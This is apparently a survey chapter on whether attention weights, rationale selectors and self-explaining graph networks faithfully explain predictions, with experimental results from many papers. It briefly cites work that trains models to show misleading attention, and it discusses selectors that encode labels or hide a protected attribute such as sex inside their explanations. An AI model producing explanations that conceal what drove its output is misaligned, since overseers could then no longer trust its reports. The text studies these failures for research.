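TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

Here a is the new network and b is the original. TVD is the distance between their outputs, KL measures the difference between their attention weights, and λ sets how strongly training rewards that difference.

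For the fourth test, a diagnostic, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that processes each word without its context, and imposed attention weights from elsewhere on it. If the weights identify informative words, they should help this network too. The table shows F1 scores, except in the JSD row.

| | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
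| LSTM with equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| LSTM retrained to have different attention | 0.775 | 0.942 | 0.823 | 0.906 |
| JSD between its weights and the original's | 0.409 | 0.481 | 0.514 | 0.405 |
| Simple network with equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network that learns its own weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network with the original LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
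| Simple network with a retrained LSTM's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The third and fourth rows support Jain and Wallace more than the title of the reply suggests. On all four datasets, a network with about the same accuracy as the original could have quite different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that such networks exist, but note that for the same change in output, these networks' weights differ less from the original than the weights Jain and Wallace chose separately for each text.

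Wiegreffe and Pinter put more emphasis on the last two rows. The original weights were the most useful guide on three datasets and nearly tied on anaemia, while the weights from retrained networks were much worse everywhere except anaemia. They conclude that ordinary attention captures something meaningful about the words. That seems right, but the diagnostic tests whether the weights are useful to a different network. A network that relied on odd words and gave them high weights would fail the test, even though its weights would accurately show what it relied on. The retrained networks in the last row also had more extreme attention than those in the third, and the diabetes network's own F1 score was only 0.690.

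In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), researchers trained models to show misleading attention without losing much accuracy.

### Another explanation or a false one

The two sides use "explanation" differently, which obscures what their experiments have in common. A retrained LSTM with different attention weights is a different network, and its weights describe its own final sum, as with the two tissue classifiers. Its existence therefore doesn't make the original network's explanation false. It does mean that the data and the accuracy don't determine the attention weights, so a heat map from one network is poor evidence about which words matter for the task in general.

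No network produced Jain and Wallace's changed weights. The trained LSTM never used the weights on "was", so they are a false account of how it classified the film review. In this respect, Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that finding alternative weights does not produce an equally good explanation. But the experiment also shows that the original LSTM's output hardly depends on where the weight goes. Somebody who sees "waste" highlighted will probably think, wrongly, that the LSTM's output would have been less negative if the weight had been elsewhere.

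Randomly shuffling the attention weights left the output almost the same, which is evidence against reading the weights as explanations. One objection is that the weights come from a trained component, so training had not prepared the network for shuffled ones. But unfamiliar changes are usually a concern because they disrupt a model, and the shuffling barely changed the output. Weights found by deliberate search are weaker evidence, because a search can exploit unusual combinations.

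Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that Jain and Wallace's demand makes sense if an explanation has to show how the inputs lead to the output, but if it only has to be plausible, they say, researchers need to ask people. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) ran experiments with people to test whether attention helps them understand a model, and concluded that it cannot serve as an explanation. These experiments are evidence about how useful heat maps are, and even a faithful heat map could be of little use.

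### Removing what attention ranks highest

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard than Jain and Wallace by asking only whether the weights rank the vectors that enter the attention layer by their importance to the final decision. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and reran the last part of the network. The tasks were to classify Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics and to predict the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews, using five or ten classes.

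The first experiments used recurrent networks whose last attention layer assigns weights to the sentences of a document, usually ten or fewer. Removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the decision more often than removing a random one. In 7.6% to 12.2% of cases, depending on the dataset, removing the top sentence changed the decision but removing the random one did not, while the reverse happened in less than 3%. In 84% to 90% of cases, however, neither removal changed the decision.

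A text can contain the same evidence several times, so a decision can survive the removal of the top sentence even if that sentence was important. Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one at a time until the decision changed, and compared different orders of removal. If attention identified the most important items, removing them in order of attention should have changed decisions quickly. Ranking the items by the gradient of the decision with respect to their attention weights usually changed decisions after fewer removals. For every network with an encoder, which mixes information between tokens before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order in at least 1.6 times as many texts as it needed more. Repeated evidence cannot explain this difference, because both orders were tested on the same texts.

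The results depended heavily on the type of encoder. With a recurrent encoder, changing a decision often required removing a large share of the tokens. With a convolutional encoder, which mixes in only the two neighbours on each side, it required removing far fewer. Without an encoder it required fewer still, and attention ranked tokens about as well as gradients did, or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's results for their simple network. Attention is a more reliable guide to which words matter when each vector still represents a single word.

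### What changes in a transformer

In the 2019 networks, an encoder combined information across words and one attention layer summarised the result. In a transformer, every layer uses attention to combine this information. Each position gets a new vector made from the value vectors of the positions it can attend to, and the next layer starts from these vectors.

Suppose the first layer builds the vector at position 2 from 90% of token 1's value and 10% of token 2's. If the second layer puts all its attention weight on position 2, a heat map of those weights highlights token 2, although most of the information came from token 1. Real transformers reduce this effect by adding each position's previous vector back in, but they also repeat the mixing in every layer.

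Each layer also contains several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights and values. The smallest version of the language model GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so every position has 144 sets of weights. A single heat map can show only some of these sets or their average. If one head puts all its weight on token 1 and another puts all its weight on token 2, the average gives each token a weight of 0.5, even if the second head has no effect on the output and only token 1 matters.

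Longer texts also make the weights within a head less meaningful. If a head's value vectors have 64 entries and the text has 200 tokens, the 200 weights need to satisfy only 65 equations to sum to one and produce exactly the same output. The weights can therefore vary in at least 135 directions without changing the head's output. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists two proposed corrections. Brunner and colleagues addressed this freedom in the weights mathematically, and Kobayashi and colleagues took account of the size of the vectors that the weights multiply. The second correction would help with the example of weights 0.8 and 0.2, although size alone does not show whether a token counts for or against a class. *Order in the Court* also cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked why the faithfulness of attention should matter when methods designed to measure the importance of inputs already exist.

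### Tests on language models in 2026

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides of the 2019 dispute relied mainly on experiments. More recent work also relies mainly on experiments, but on language models that generate text. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions that forbid a model to use a certain word. In the cases where the model tended most strongly to produce the word, attention to the word in the instruction averaged 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 either way. The weights showed where the model took information from but not whether it would follow the instruction.

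A more direct test is to change the attention weights and measure the effect on predictions. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which some researchers think help a model carry information through a sentence. They did this in every layer and head before the softmax, which increased the weights on these tokens by 16% to 24%. If the weights made these tokens useful, predictions that depend on earlier context should have improved. GPT-2 and a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B did slightly better over short distances and slightly worse over longer ones. A larger Llama model got worse, but that result comes from only two runs.

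Adding commas near clause boundaries did less damage to predictions than adding random words. Dangal and Shakya infer that such tokens are useful more for the information in their hidden states than for the amount of attention they receive. The experiments fit this idea but do not establish it, because Dangal and Shakya checked the shift in attention only over a distance of five tokens and inserted the random words in different places from the commas.

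Their last argument is weaker. They claim that how quickly attention fades with distance does not predict how well a model retrieves facts, and they cite a comparison between OPT-1.3B and the smaller Llama model. But attention faded less in OPT, and OPT was also better at retrieval at a distance of 80 tokens, as one would expect if attention did matter. It ranked the right name above three wrong ones in 84.0% of trials, against 58.5% for Llama.

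Neither study tests whether a heat map identifies the important words in a particular text. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested this on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They averaged attention over all layers and heads, kept the 20% of tokens with the highest weights, and either deleted the other tokens or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They compared this selection with random selections of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of random selections that preserved the original prediction less well than attention's selection, so 50% is chance.

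With deletion, attention scored below 50% in only 4 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. Gradients, which Serrano and Smith found to be the better guide, scored below 50% in 14. These results are not directly comparable with Serrano and Smith's, because they used gradients with respect to the attention weights and changed only the last attention layer. Still, attention did better here than the 2019 debate suggests, at least against random selection, which is a weak baseline.

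The result can depend on whether the other tokens are deleted or replaced. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. On IMDB reviews, the same model's win rate was higher with replacement (91.8%) than with deletion (71.3%). For Qwen 2.5 on e-SNLI, both methods gave about 77%, which is much better evidence that attention finds useful words. Switching methods moved 5 of the 28 combinations across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. The wording of the prompt also mattered. GPT-2's win rate on film-review sentences ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% across five versions of the prompt. Agreement with the words that people had marked as evidence did not help predict the win rate.

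*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because findings vary across tasks and models. A good result for one model's attention weights is therefore little reason to trust an attention heat map from another. Anyone who wants to use a heat map as an explanation has to test it on the same model, task and prompt, altering the text in more than one way.

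## Networks that select the evidence they predict from

A word with a tiny attention weight still reaches the rest of the network. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) proposed a stricter design with two networks. A selector decides whether to keep each word of a text, and a predictor receives only the kept words, which they call a rationale.

### Training a selector

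Let zₜ be 1 if the selector keeps word t and 0 if it drops it. The cost for one text with the correct rating y is

(prediction − y)² + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The first term rewards accuracy. The second penalises each selected word, and the third penalises each switch between selected and unselected words, which favours phrases over scattered words. The training data contain ratings but no labels showing which words should be selected.

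Training normally follows the slope of the cost, but a yes-or-no choice has no slope. The selector therefore outputs a probability for each choice, and training minimises the average cost over random selections. Lei and colleagues estimate the gradient from

∇E[cost] = E[cost × ∇log p(z)]

where p(z) is the probability that the selector gives to the selection z. They draw a few selections, compute the cost of each, and average the results.

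Suppose a text has a single word, which the selector keeps with probability p = 0.5, and the loss is 0.1 with the word and 0.4 without it. The expected loss is 0.4 − 0.3p, so the true slope is −0.3 and training should raise p. A sample that keeps the word gives a slope estimate of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and one that drops it gives −0.4/0.5 = −0.8. The two estimates average to the true slope, but both are far from it and the first has the wrong sign. Subtracting a baseline of 0.25 from both losses would make each estimate exactly −0.3.

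Later designs use such baselines or replace the hard choice with a smooth approximation during training. The survey *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports that Bastings and colleagues got better results with a smooth method in 2019.

Lei and colleagues tested their network on about 1,000 beer reviews in which people had marked the sentences about each aspect of the beer. Of the words the network selected to predict the appearance rating, 96.3% came from sentences about appearance. The figure was 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. Selecting about as many words by attention weight gave 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3%. The ratings for different aspects correlate strongly, so a network could predict the appearance rating from comments about taste. To make this less likely, Lei and colleagues trained on reviews in which the correlation was weaker.

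These figures measure agreement with human markings, so they are evidence of plausibility. A second test comes closer to measuring sufficiency. On a help forum for the Ubuntu operating system, searching with 11.6% of the words in a question found similar questions slightly better than searching with the whole question body (a mean average precision of 54.6 against 53.0).

### L2X and INVASE

L2X, by Chen and colleagues (2018), and INVASE, by Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), apply the same idea to any input with separate features, such as the pixels of an image or the entries in a patient's record. *Have We Learned to Explain?*, by Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), shows that both have essentially the same objective of maximizing the probability of the correct output given a small set of selected features.

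L2X fixes the maximum number of features, k, in advance. During training it draws k times from a smooth approximation to a discrete choice, so gradients can pass through the selection. INVASE keeps or drops each feature independently and penalizes each one it keeps. It uses the predictions of another network that receives the full input as a baseline to reduce the noise in its gradient estimates.

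The training target determines what the selection explains. If the target is the true label, the predictor is itself the classifier, and the selection is a built-in explanation, as in the rationale network. If the target is another model's output, the two networks are trained to reproduce that output, and the selection is a post-hoc explanation of that model. Chen and colleagues introduced L2X to explain trained models, while INVASE selects features relevant to a label. Jethani and colleagues trained both methods on true labels, so their results concern networks that explain their own predictions.

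### What deleting words guarantees

The predictor receives only the words the selector keeps, so it must give the same output for any two texts that lead to the same selected words in the same positions. But the selector receives the whole text, so a word it drops can still affect which words it keeps.

A selector could determine the sentiment of a whole film review, then pass the predictor a single comma if the review is negative or a single full stop if it is positive. The predictor would only have to learn which mark goes with which label. If the selector were always right, the predictions would be too, but the explanation would be a punctuation mark, which doesn't show what made the review positive or negative. Researchers call this encoding, because the selection itself signals the label, rather than the content of the selected text.

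If a comma and a phrase both lead to the right prediction, the cost function even favours the comma. With λ₁ = 0.0003 and λ₂ = 0.0006, typical of the values Lei and colleagues used, the penalty for selecting a six-word phrase in the middle of a review is 6 × 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0030, while the penalty for a single comma is 0.0015.

Joint training permits this because the predictor receives only what the selector has chosen. Suppose half of all reviews are negative and every review contains both punctuation marks. The probability that a review is negative is 0.5 given that it contains a comma, but 1 given that this selector picked the comma. The predictor learns the second probability, and the loss function does not include the first.

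The comma example shows why DeYoung and colleagues called such networks inherently faithful only if the selector and the predictor are independent. This explanation also passes their sufficiency test perfectly, because the comma alone produces the same output.

The review article *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a version that trains the two networks separately, mainly because joint training is difficult. Training then no longer rewards the selector for developing a code with the predictor. But if the selector's output already encodes the label, a predictor trained on that output would still learn the code.

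### Checking the words left out

In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) call this failure degeneration and report signs of it in the design by Lei and colleagues. They trained the network to classify comments on a beer's appearance as positive or negative. Most of these comments begin with a colour word such as "yellow", and the network tended to select those words. Yu and colleagues suspect that the selector used some colours to signal a positive label and others a negative one. The selected words alone do not prove this, because drinkers may also care about colour. But the colours were a poor substitute for the rest of the comment, since accuracy was only 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that received the full text.

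Their remedy adds a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the words left out. If L_p is the predictor's loss and L_c is the complement predictor's loss, the selector pays a penalty of

max(L_p − L_c + h, 0)

The penalty is zero only when the left-out words predict the label worse than the selected words by at least h. If the selector selects a comma and leaves out phrases like "pretty gross", the complement predictor can use those phrases to predict the label, so the penalty applies.

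Yu and colleagues also built an "introspective" selector, which first predicts the label from the full text and then chooses words to suit that label. This makes encoding easier because the selector already has the label to encode. The table gives percentage accuracy on comments about a beer's appearance and on sentences that express one of 19 types of relation. The selections averaged eight words for the beer comments and six for the relation sentences.

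| Network | Beer, selected words | Beer, words left out | Relations, selected words | Relations, words left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All words selected | 87.1 | 51.3 | 77.8 | 4.9 |
| Random selection | 74.3 | 83.1 | 51.8 | 64.9 |
| Original design | 81.4 | 74.6 | 73.5 | 36.8 |
| Original with complement control | 82.9 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 30.9 |
| Introspective | 87.0 | 85.8 | 75.2 | 56.6 |
| Introspective with complement control | 85.3 | 73.6 | 76.2 | 29.1 |

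On the beer comments, the introspective network without complement control was practically as accurate as a classifier given the full text, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would have chosen it. But the words it left out predicted the label better than the words left over from a random selection. Its selections had removed almost none of the evidence, so much of its accuracy must have come from encoding.

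Complement control reduced the problem but lowered accuracy on the beer comments by 1.7 percentage points. The left-out words still gave 73.6% accuracy, far above the 51.3% possible with no words, perhaps because eight selected words cannot contain all the evidence. When two people tried to guess the sentiment from the left-out words, they judged the evidence insufficient in 54.0% of cases, compared with 43.5% for the original design.

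The penalty can also make selections too long. In a sentence about working for a software company to pay off college loans, the words "software company" were enough to identify the relation, but the network also selected "working for a" and "loans". Yu and colleagues suggest that such extra words happen to correlate with the label in the dataset.

They prove that any selection that is sufficient, short and leaves little information in the other words minimises their loss. This doesn't rule out encoding. A selector could pass on "pretty gross" together with a comma, and the predictor could predict from the comma alone. The left-out words would then contain no evidence, so the explanation would look convincing while misrepresenting what the predictor used. Complement control therefore checks where the information is, and a separate test has to check which selected words the predictor depends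 on.

### How much a selection can carry

Jethani and colleagues prove that encoding can be the best solution to the joint objective. The optimal selector picks at most one feature when the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the objective penalizes every selected feature. The selector then classifies the input by itself and signals the class through its choice of feature. A similar result holds for graph networks that highlight their own subgraphs.

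On MNIST, L2X came close to this extreme, identifying the digit with 96.0% accuracy while passing on only one pixel out of 784. That pixel's position can indicate the digit, even though its brightness alone cannot distinguish ten digits. With up to two pixels, there are 307,721 possible selections, enough to encode both the selector's predicted digit and its confidence.

The joint objective also lets the selector omit features that matter only because they determine which other features are relevant. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, in patients with chest pain. Doctors predict the risk of death from heart imaging if troponin is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more informative if it is normal. A selector can use troponin to choose the image and then leave troponin out of the explanation, even though it affected every prediction. The predictor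 doesn't need the troponin result as an input because it can infer it from which image it receives.

### EVAL-X and REAL-X

To detect encoding, Jethani and colleagues train a separate network, EVAL-X, to predict the label from random subsets of the features. Each feature has a 50% chance of appearing, whatever the input, so the choice of features carries no information about the label, and EVAL-X can learn only from their values. They then give EVAL-X the features a selector has chosen and measure EVAL-X's accuracy. Given only a comma, it would assign a probability of about 0.5 to each sentiment.

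Remove and retrain (ROAR) would not work here, because the retrained network could learn the code too. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) separately argues that popular explanation methods score poorly under ROAR mainly because the test makes an unrealistic assumption.

REAL-X trains its predictor on random subsets of the input, as EVAL-X does for evaluation, and uses the selections to train only the selector. The predictor therefore never adapts to a code in the selections. For comparison, Jethani and colleagues built BASE-X, which uses the same optimisation method as REAL-X but trains both networks jointly.

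They first used three synthetic datasets with 11 features each, where the sign of feature 11 determined which of two groups of other features affected the label, much as troponin does in the medical example. On MNIST and the X-rays, they chose the smallest selection that kept accuracy within five points of the accuracy of a network given the full input. The table combines results from all three kinds of data. The last column gives the average rank, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), that two radiologists assigned to explanations for 50 chest X-rays.

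| Method | How often it selected feature 11 | MNIST accuracy | MNIST accuracy of EVAL-X | Radiologists' rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 100% | 93.8% | 86.7% | 1.08 |
| L2X | 24.3% to 61.5% | 96.0% | 11.4% | 3.57 |
| INVASE | 37.6% to 47.2% | 93.1% | 50.3% | 2.85 |
| BASE-X | 24.5% to 35.0% | 92.8% | 56.9% | 2.29 |

L2X had the highest accuracy of the four on MNIST, but EVAL-X did little better than chance when predicting from the pixels L2X selected. BASE-X also did much worse than REAL-X, so the optimisation method cannot explain REAL-X's advantage. INVASE's low score may have another cause, since Jethani and colleagues observed that it optimised poorly and selected much the same pixels for every digit.

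REAL-X also has drawbacks. In one synthetic dataset, 10.7% of the features it selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE and BASE-X. On MNIST, EVAL-X was still seven percentage points less accurate than REAL-X's own predictor on the same pixels, although both networks had been trained on random subsets. The selector may have learned to exploit mistakes specific to its own predictor, which EVAL-X would not share because it was trained separately.

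The X-ray task was to distinguish enlarged hearts from normal ones. L2X was 75.0% accurate, but EVAL-X reached only 54.0% with the same image regions. The corresponding figures for BASE-X were 74.3% and 51.7%. About half the images showed an enlarged heart, so 54.0% and 51.7% are close to chance. Jethani and colleagues report that REAL-X did better. Its selections lay around the margins of the heart, which doctors examine to make this diagnosis.

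The radiologists ranked the explanations by whether the visible regions were enough for a diagnosis. They clearly preferred REAL-X, which suggests that its selections contain usable evidence. This preference is not evidence that the explanations are faithful, because the radiologists did not test how the network reached its answer.

EVAL-X is a learned network, so Jethani and colleagues checked it on the synthetic data by training a separate network for each of the 2,048 possible feature subsets. EVAL-X gave slightly lower scores than these networks but ranked the methods in the same order, except for L2X and INVASE on one dataset, where EVAL-X scored them almost equally. Images have too many feature subsets for this check.

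### Defining encoding

A comma is easy to recognise as an empty explanation, but a selector can also encode the label with meaningful words. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, wanted a general definition that would cover such cases. Puli and colleagues identify encoding by whether the selection predicts the label better than the selected values alone could, and express this as a conditional dependence. In simplified form, a selection encodes the label if

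P(label | selected values, and that the selector chose them) ≠ P(label | selected values)

For the comma, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.5. EVAL-X detects this code because it estimates the right side. However, *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* reports two simple encoding schemes that achieve the best possible EVAL-X scores.

An invented set of 100 film reviews shows how a high score can coexist with encoding. All 50 positive reviews contain the word "good", all 50 negative reviews contain "terrible", and 25 reviews in each group contain both words. A selector that uses the full text passes on "good" for every positive review and "terrible" for every negative one.

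Of the 75 reviews that contain "good", 50 are positive, so EVAL-X gives "good" a two-thirds probability of being from a positive review. It gives "terrible" the same probability of being from a negative one. It therefore classifies all 100 reviews correctly from the one word the selector shows it. If the selector had shown both words whenever both were present, EVAL-X would have had to guess in 50 reviews and would have got about 75 right. Encoding accounts for the difference, because the selector uses the rest of the review to decide which of the two words to show.

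Here the left side of the definition is 1 and the right side is two-thirds, so the selection is encoding even though each word is real evidence. A reader who sees only "good" can't tell that the same review contains "terrible", or what decided between the two words. EVAL-X reliably detects codes made from uninformative features, but high EVAL-X accuracy doesn't rule out encoding.

Jethani and colleagues claim that training the predictor separately eliminates encoding. That is true when the selector uses commas to encode the label, but the claim seems too strong for this case. A REAL-X selector would also gain from showing "good" in positive reviews and "terrible" in negative ones, because its predictor would give the same label probabilities for those words as EVAL-X. The problem isn't limited to selector networks, as Puli and colleagues also report encoding in explanations written by a language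 model.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* points out that EVAL-X uses a different network from the one that made the prediction to test whether the selected features justify the label. A good score therefore gives evidence about the data but little about how the original predictor works.

### An adversarial selector

In the film-review example, another selector could mislead the predictor by showing it "terrible" from a positive review that contains both words. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of attack as a safeguard. The names Merlin and Arthur come from a protocol in interactive proof theory. Merlin is a selector trained to help the predictor, Arthur, find the correct class. Morgana is a selector trained to make Arthur choose the wrong class. Arthur does not know which selector sent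 the features and may answer "don't know".

Suppose Merlin shows a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island, although both kinds of image contain sea and sky. If Arthur accepts this code, Morgana can show him the sky from a boat picture and he will classify the picture as an island. Arthur does better if he answers "don't know" to both patches, because Merlin then has to show a feature that appears only in images of the right class.

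The guarantee concerns precision. Take the features that Merlin selects from one input, and find all other inputs that contain the same features. Precision is the probability that such an input has the same class, averaged over Merlin's selections. It is 0.5 for the comma and two-thirds for "good". Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − rε_s / (1 − ε_c + rε_s/B), where r = κ/α

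Here ε_c limits how often Arthur fails to predict the correct class when Merlin selects, and ε_s limits how often he predicts the wrong class when Morgana selects. Both limits apply to each class separately, and anyone with test data can measure them. B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller.

The remaining quantities are harder to establish. α compares Morgana's success with Merlin's on inputs where Morgana could use the same features. If Morgana is a weak attacker, α is small, and a low ε_s may only mean that she missed an existing weakness. κ describes a troublesome correlation in the data, in which a set of features is spread over many inputs in one class but concentrated in a few inputs in the other.

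For two equally large classes, with ε_c = 0.05 and ε_s = 0.02, the formula gives the following bounds:

| κ/α | Guaranteed precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.44 |

The measured error rates are the same in every row, but with κ/α = 50 the bound is too low to be useful. In the film-review example, Morgana could mislead Arthur on half of the inputs. With ε_c = 0, ε_s = 0.5 and κ/α = 1, the bound is 0.67, so the attack reveals a weakness that would not show up in EVAL-X's perfect accuracy.

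Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate κ with 14 images of six fish and six fruits. In one class, six images each show a different fish and one shows all six fruits. The other class swaps the fish and fruits. Every object appears once in each class, so its precision is 0.5. Yet if Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, Arthur classifies 12 of the 14 images correctly. Morgana can mislead him only on the two images that show six objects. They point out that complement control has the same weakness, because an adversary that receives the rest of the image can also exploit this fish-and-fruit code only on those two images.

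The proof assumes two classes and exactly one correct class for each input. It also needs κ and α to be known or limited, and Wäldchen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot currently confirm that a dataset has a small κ. They suspect that it is computationally hard for a selector to find a set of features that exploits a large κ, but they do not prove this. Morgana's strength is easier to ensure for small tables. For example, there are only 3,432 ways to select seven of 14 columns, so Morgana can try them all. For images, one has to argue that Morgana's search is about as powerful as Merlin's.

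They checked the bound on pairs of MNIST digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9, assuming that κ and α had little effect on the result. The bound stayed below the measured precision across ten training runs. It was close to the measured value for large selections and much too low for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to stop predicting one of the two classes.

Wäldchen and colleagues ran a more practical test on US census data. They trained the classifier, Arthur, to accept only men, let Merlin show it just one feature, and penalised Merlin for showing sex. Without Morgana, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, so the choice of feature signalled sex to Arthur but hid it from anyone reading the explanation. When Arthur was trained to resist Morgana, the same penalty no longer stopped Merlin from showing sex. A larger penalty stopped it, but accuracy fell to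 0.45, so Arthur could no longer discriminate between men and women.

This result depended on removing two columns, marital status and relationship, which correlate strongly with sex. With those columns present, Merlin could use them to communicate sex, and Morgana cannot prevent this because the columns are informative about the class. The bound ensures that the selected features carry information, but people still have to decide whether using them is discriminatory.

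### Learning sufficient reasons

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) train networks to output a concise sufficient reason with each prediction, meaning a small set of features that, when held fixed, keeps the prediction the same even if the other features change. For a network with a selector, it matters whether this requirement applies to the predictor alone or to the whole network.

The comma is sufficient for the predictor but not for the whole network, because changing "pretty gross" to "really lovely" while keeping the comma would make the selector send the predictor a full stop instead, reversing the prediction. The word "good" would also be insufficient for the whole network if changes elsewhere made the review negative. Running the altered text through both the selector and the predictor therefore exposes codes that a test of the predictor alone would miss.

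Training a network to meet this requirement does not guarantee that it will meet it for every input. Just 20 yes-or-no features outside the explanation give more than a million combinations to check. In practice, a test has to sample from them or consider only small changes. Many of the combinations will also be unlike anything in the training data.

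## Graph networks that highlight their own subgraphs

Selectors also work on graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. In a graph of a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. Nitrobenzene has 14 atoms: six carbons in a ring, five hydrogens, and a nitro group made of one nitrogen and two oxygens. A common graph classification task is to predict whether a molecule is mutagenic, meaning it can cause genetic mutations. Nitro groups often make molecules mutagenic, so a chemist would expect an explanation for nitrobenzene to highlight the three atoms of the nitro group.

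A graph neural network (GNN) starts with a vector for each atom and repeatedly updates it with information from the neighbouring atoms. After two rounds, each vector reflects everything up to two bonds away. The network then combines the vectors, often by adding them up, and classifies the result. Many self-explaining versions have the form

f(G) = g(e(G))

where the extractor e picks a subgraph of the graph G and the classifier g predicts the label from that subgraph. They correspond to the selector and predictor in networks for text. The extractor is itself a GNN that processes the whole molecule, so it can also encode the label in its choice of atoms.

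### Soft scores let the rest of the graph through

The extractor usually gives each node or edge a relevance score between 0 and 1. The classifier receives the whole graph, with each node's signal multiplied by its score. Users see only the nodes whose scores pass a threshold, but a node below the threshold still affects the prediction unless its score is zero.

GSAT, a widely used design, does not even push the scores towards zero. For every node with score p, its loss includes a penalty proportional to

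p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r))

where r is a baseline score chosen in advance. The penalty is zero when p = r. During training, the score is the probability of keeping the node, and GSAT treats a node at the baseline as uninformative.

*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) sets r to 0.7 on three of its four datasets. At that setting, the penalty is 0.36 for highlighting a node fully (a score of 1) and 1.20, more than three times as much, for removing it completely (a score of 0). On those datasets, the paper counts a node as part of GSAT's explanation only if its score is above 0.9.

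Suppose GSAT gives the three atoms of the nitro group a score of 1 and the other eleven atoms a score of 0.7. If every atom sends a signal of 1, multiplied by its score, the classifier receives 3 from the highlighted group and 7.7 from the atoms outside the explanation. Soft scores therefore don't guarantee that the classifier receives only the highlighted part of the input, whereas text selectors guarantee this by deleting the other words.

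### Random subgraphs as a baseline

Christiansen and colleagues tested three self-explaining GNNs on four datasets. GISST learns scores for edges and features, with a penalty that favours small explanations. ProtGNN and PIGNN compare the graph with prototypes learned in training and highlight the parts that match best. Two of the datasets contain real molecules. MUTAG labels them for mutagenicity, and BBBP labels them for whether they cross the blood-brain barrier. The other two are artificial. In Ba2Motif, the label depends on whether a random graph has a house-shaped pattern or a ring of five nodes attached to it. In BaMS, it depends on whether exactly two of three patterns are present.

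Let y be the true label, ŷ the prediction for the whole graph, ŷ_E the prediction for the explanation alone, and ŷ_C the prediction for the graph without the explanation. Two of the measures are

Fid+ = |1{ŷ = y} − 1{ŷ_C = y}|

Fid− = |1{ŷ = y} − 1{ŷ_E = y}|

where 1{·} is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. All four datasets have two classes, so each measure is 1 if the prediction changes and 0 if it stays the same. A high average Fid+ means that the explanations are necessary, and a low average Fid− means that they are sufficient.

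Christiansen and colleagues also calculated both measures for random subgraphs of the same size as the explanations. The table shows six of the 14 combinations of network and dataset they reported. PIGNN+P is one of two versions of PIGNN.

| Dataset | Network | Fid−, explanation | Fid−, random | Fid+, explanation | Fid+, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | PIGNN+P | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
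| BBBP | GISST | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| MUTAG | ProtGNN | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| MUTAG | PIGNN+P | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Ba2Motif | PIGNN+P | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| BaMS | PIGNN+P | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The random subgraphs did at least as well as the explanations on sufficiency in three of the 14 combinations, and on necessity in seven. The paper's discussion describes the networks as better at necessary explanations than at sufficient ones, but the formulas and results suggest the opposite.

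The worst case is PIGNN+P on Ba2Motif. The network classified every test graph correctly, but removing the highlighted subgraph changed only 1% of its predictions, and keeping only that subgraph changed 59%. A random subgraph would have scored better on both measures.

The four identical figures for BaMS probably have a different cause. PIGNN+P would produce them if it gave every fragment the same label. In that case, they show only that the network cannot handle fragments, and the comparison is not evidence about the explanations.

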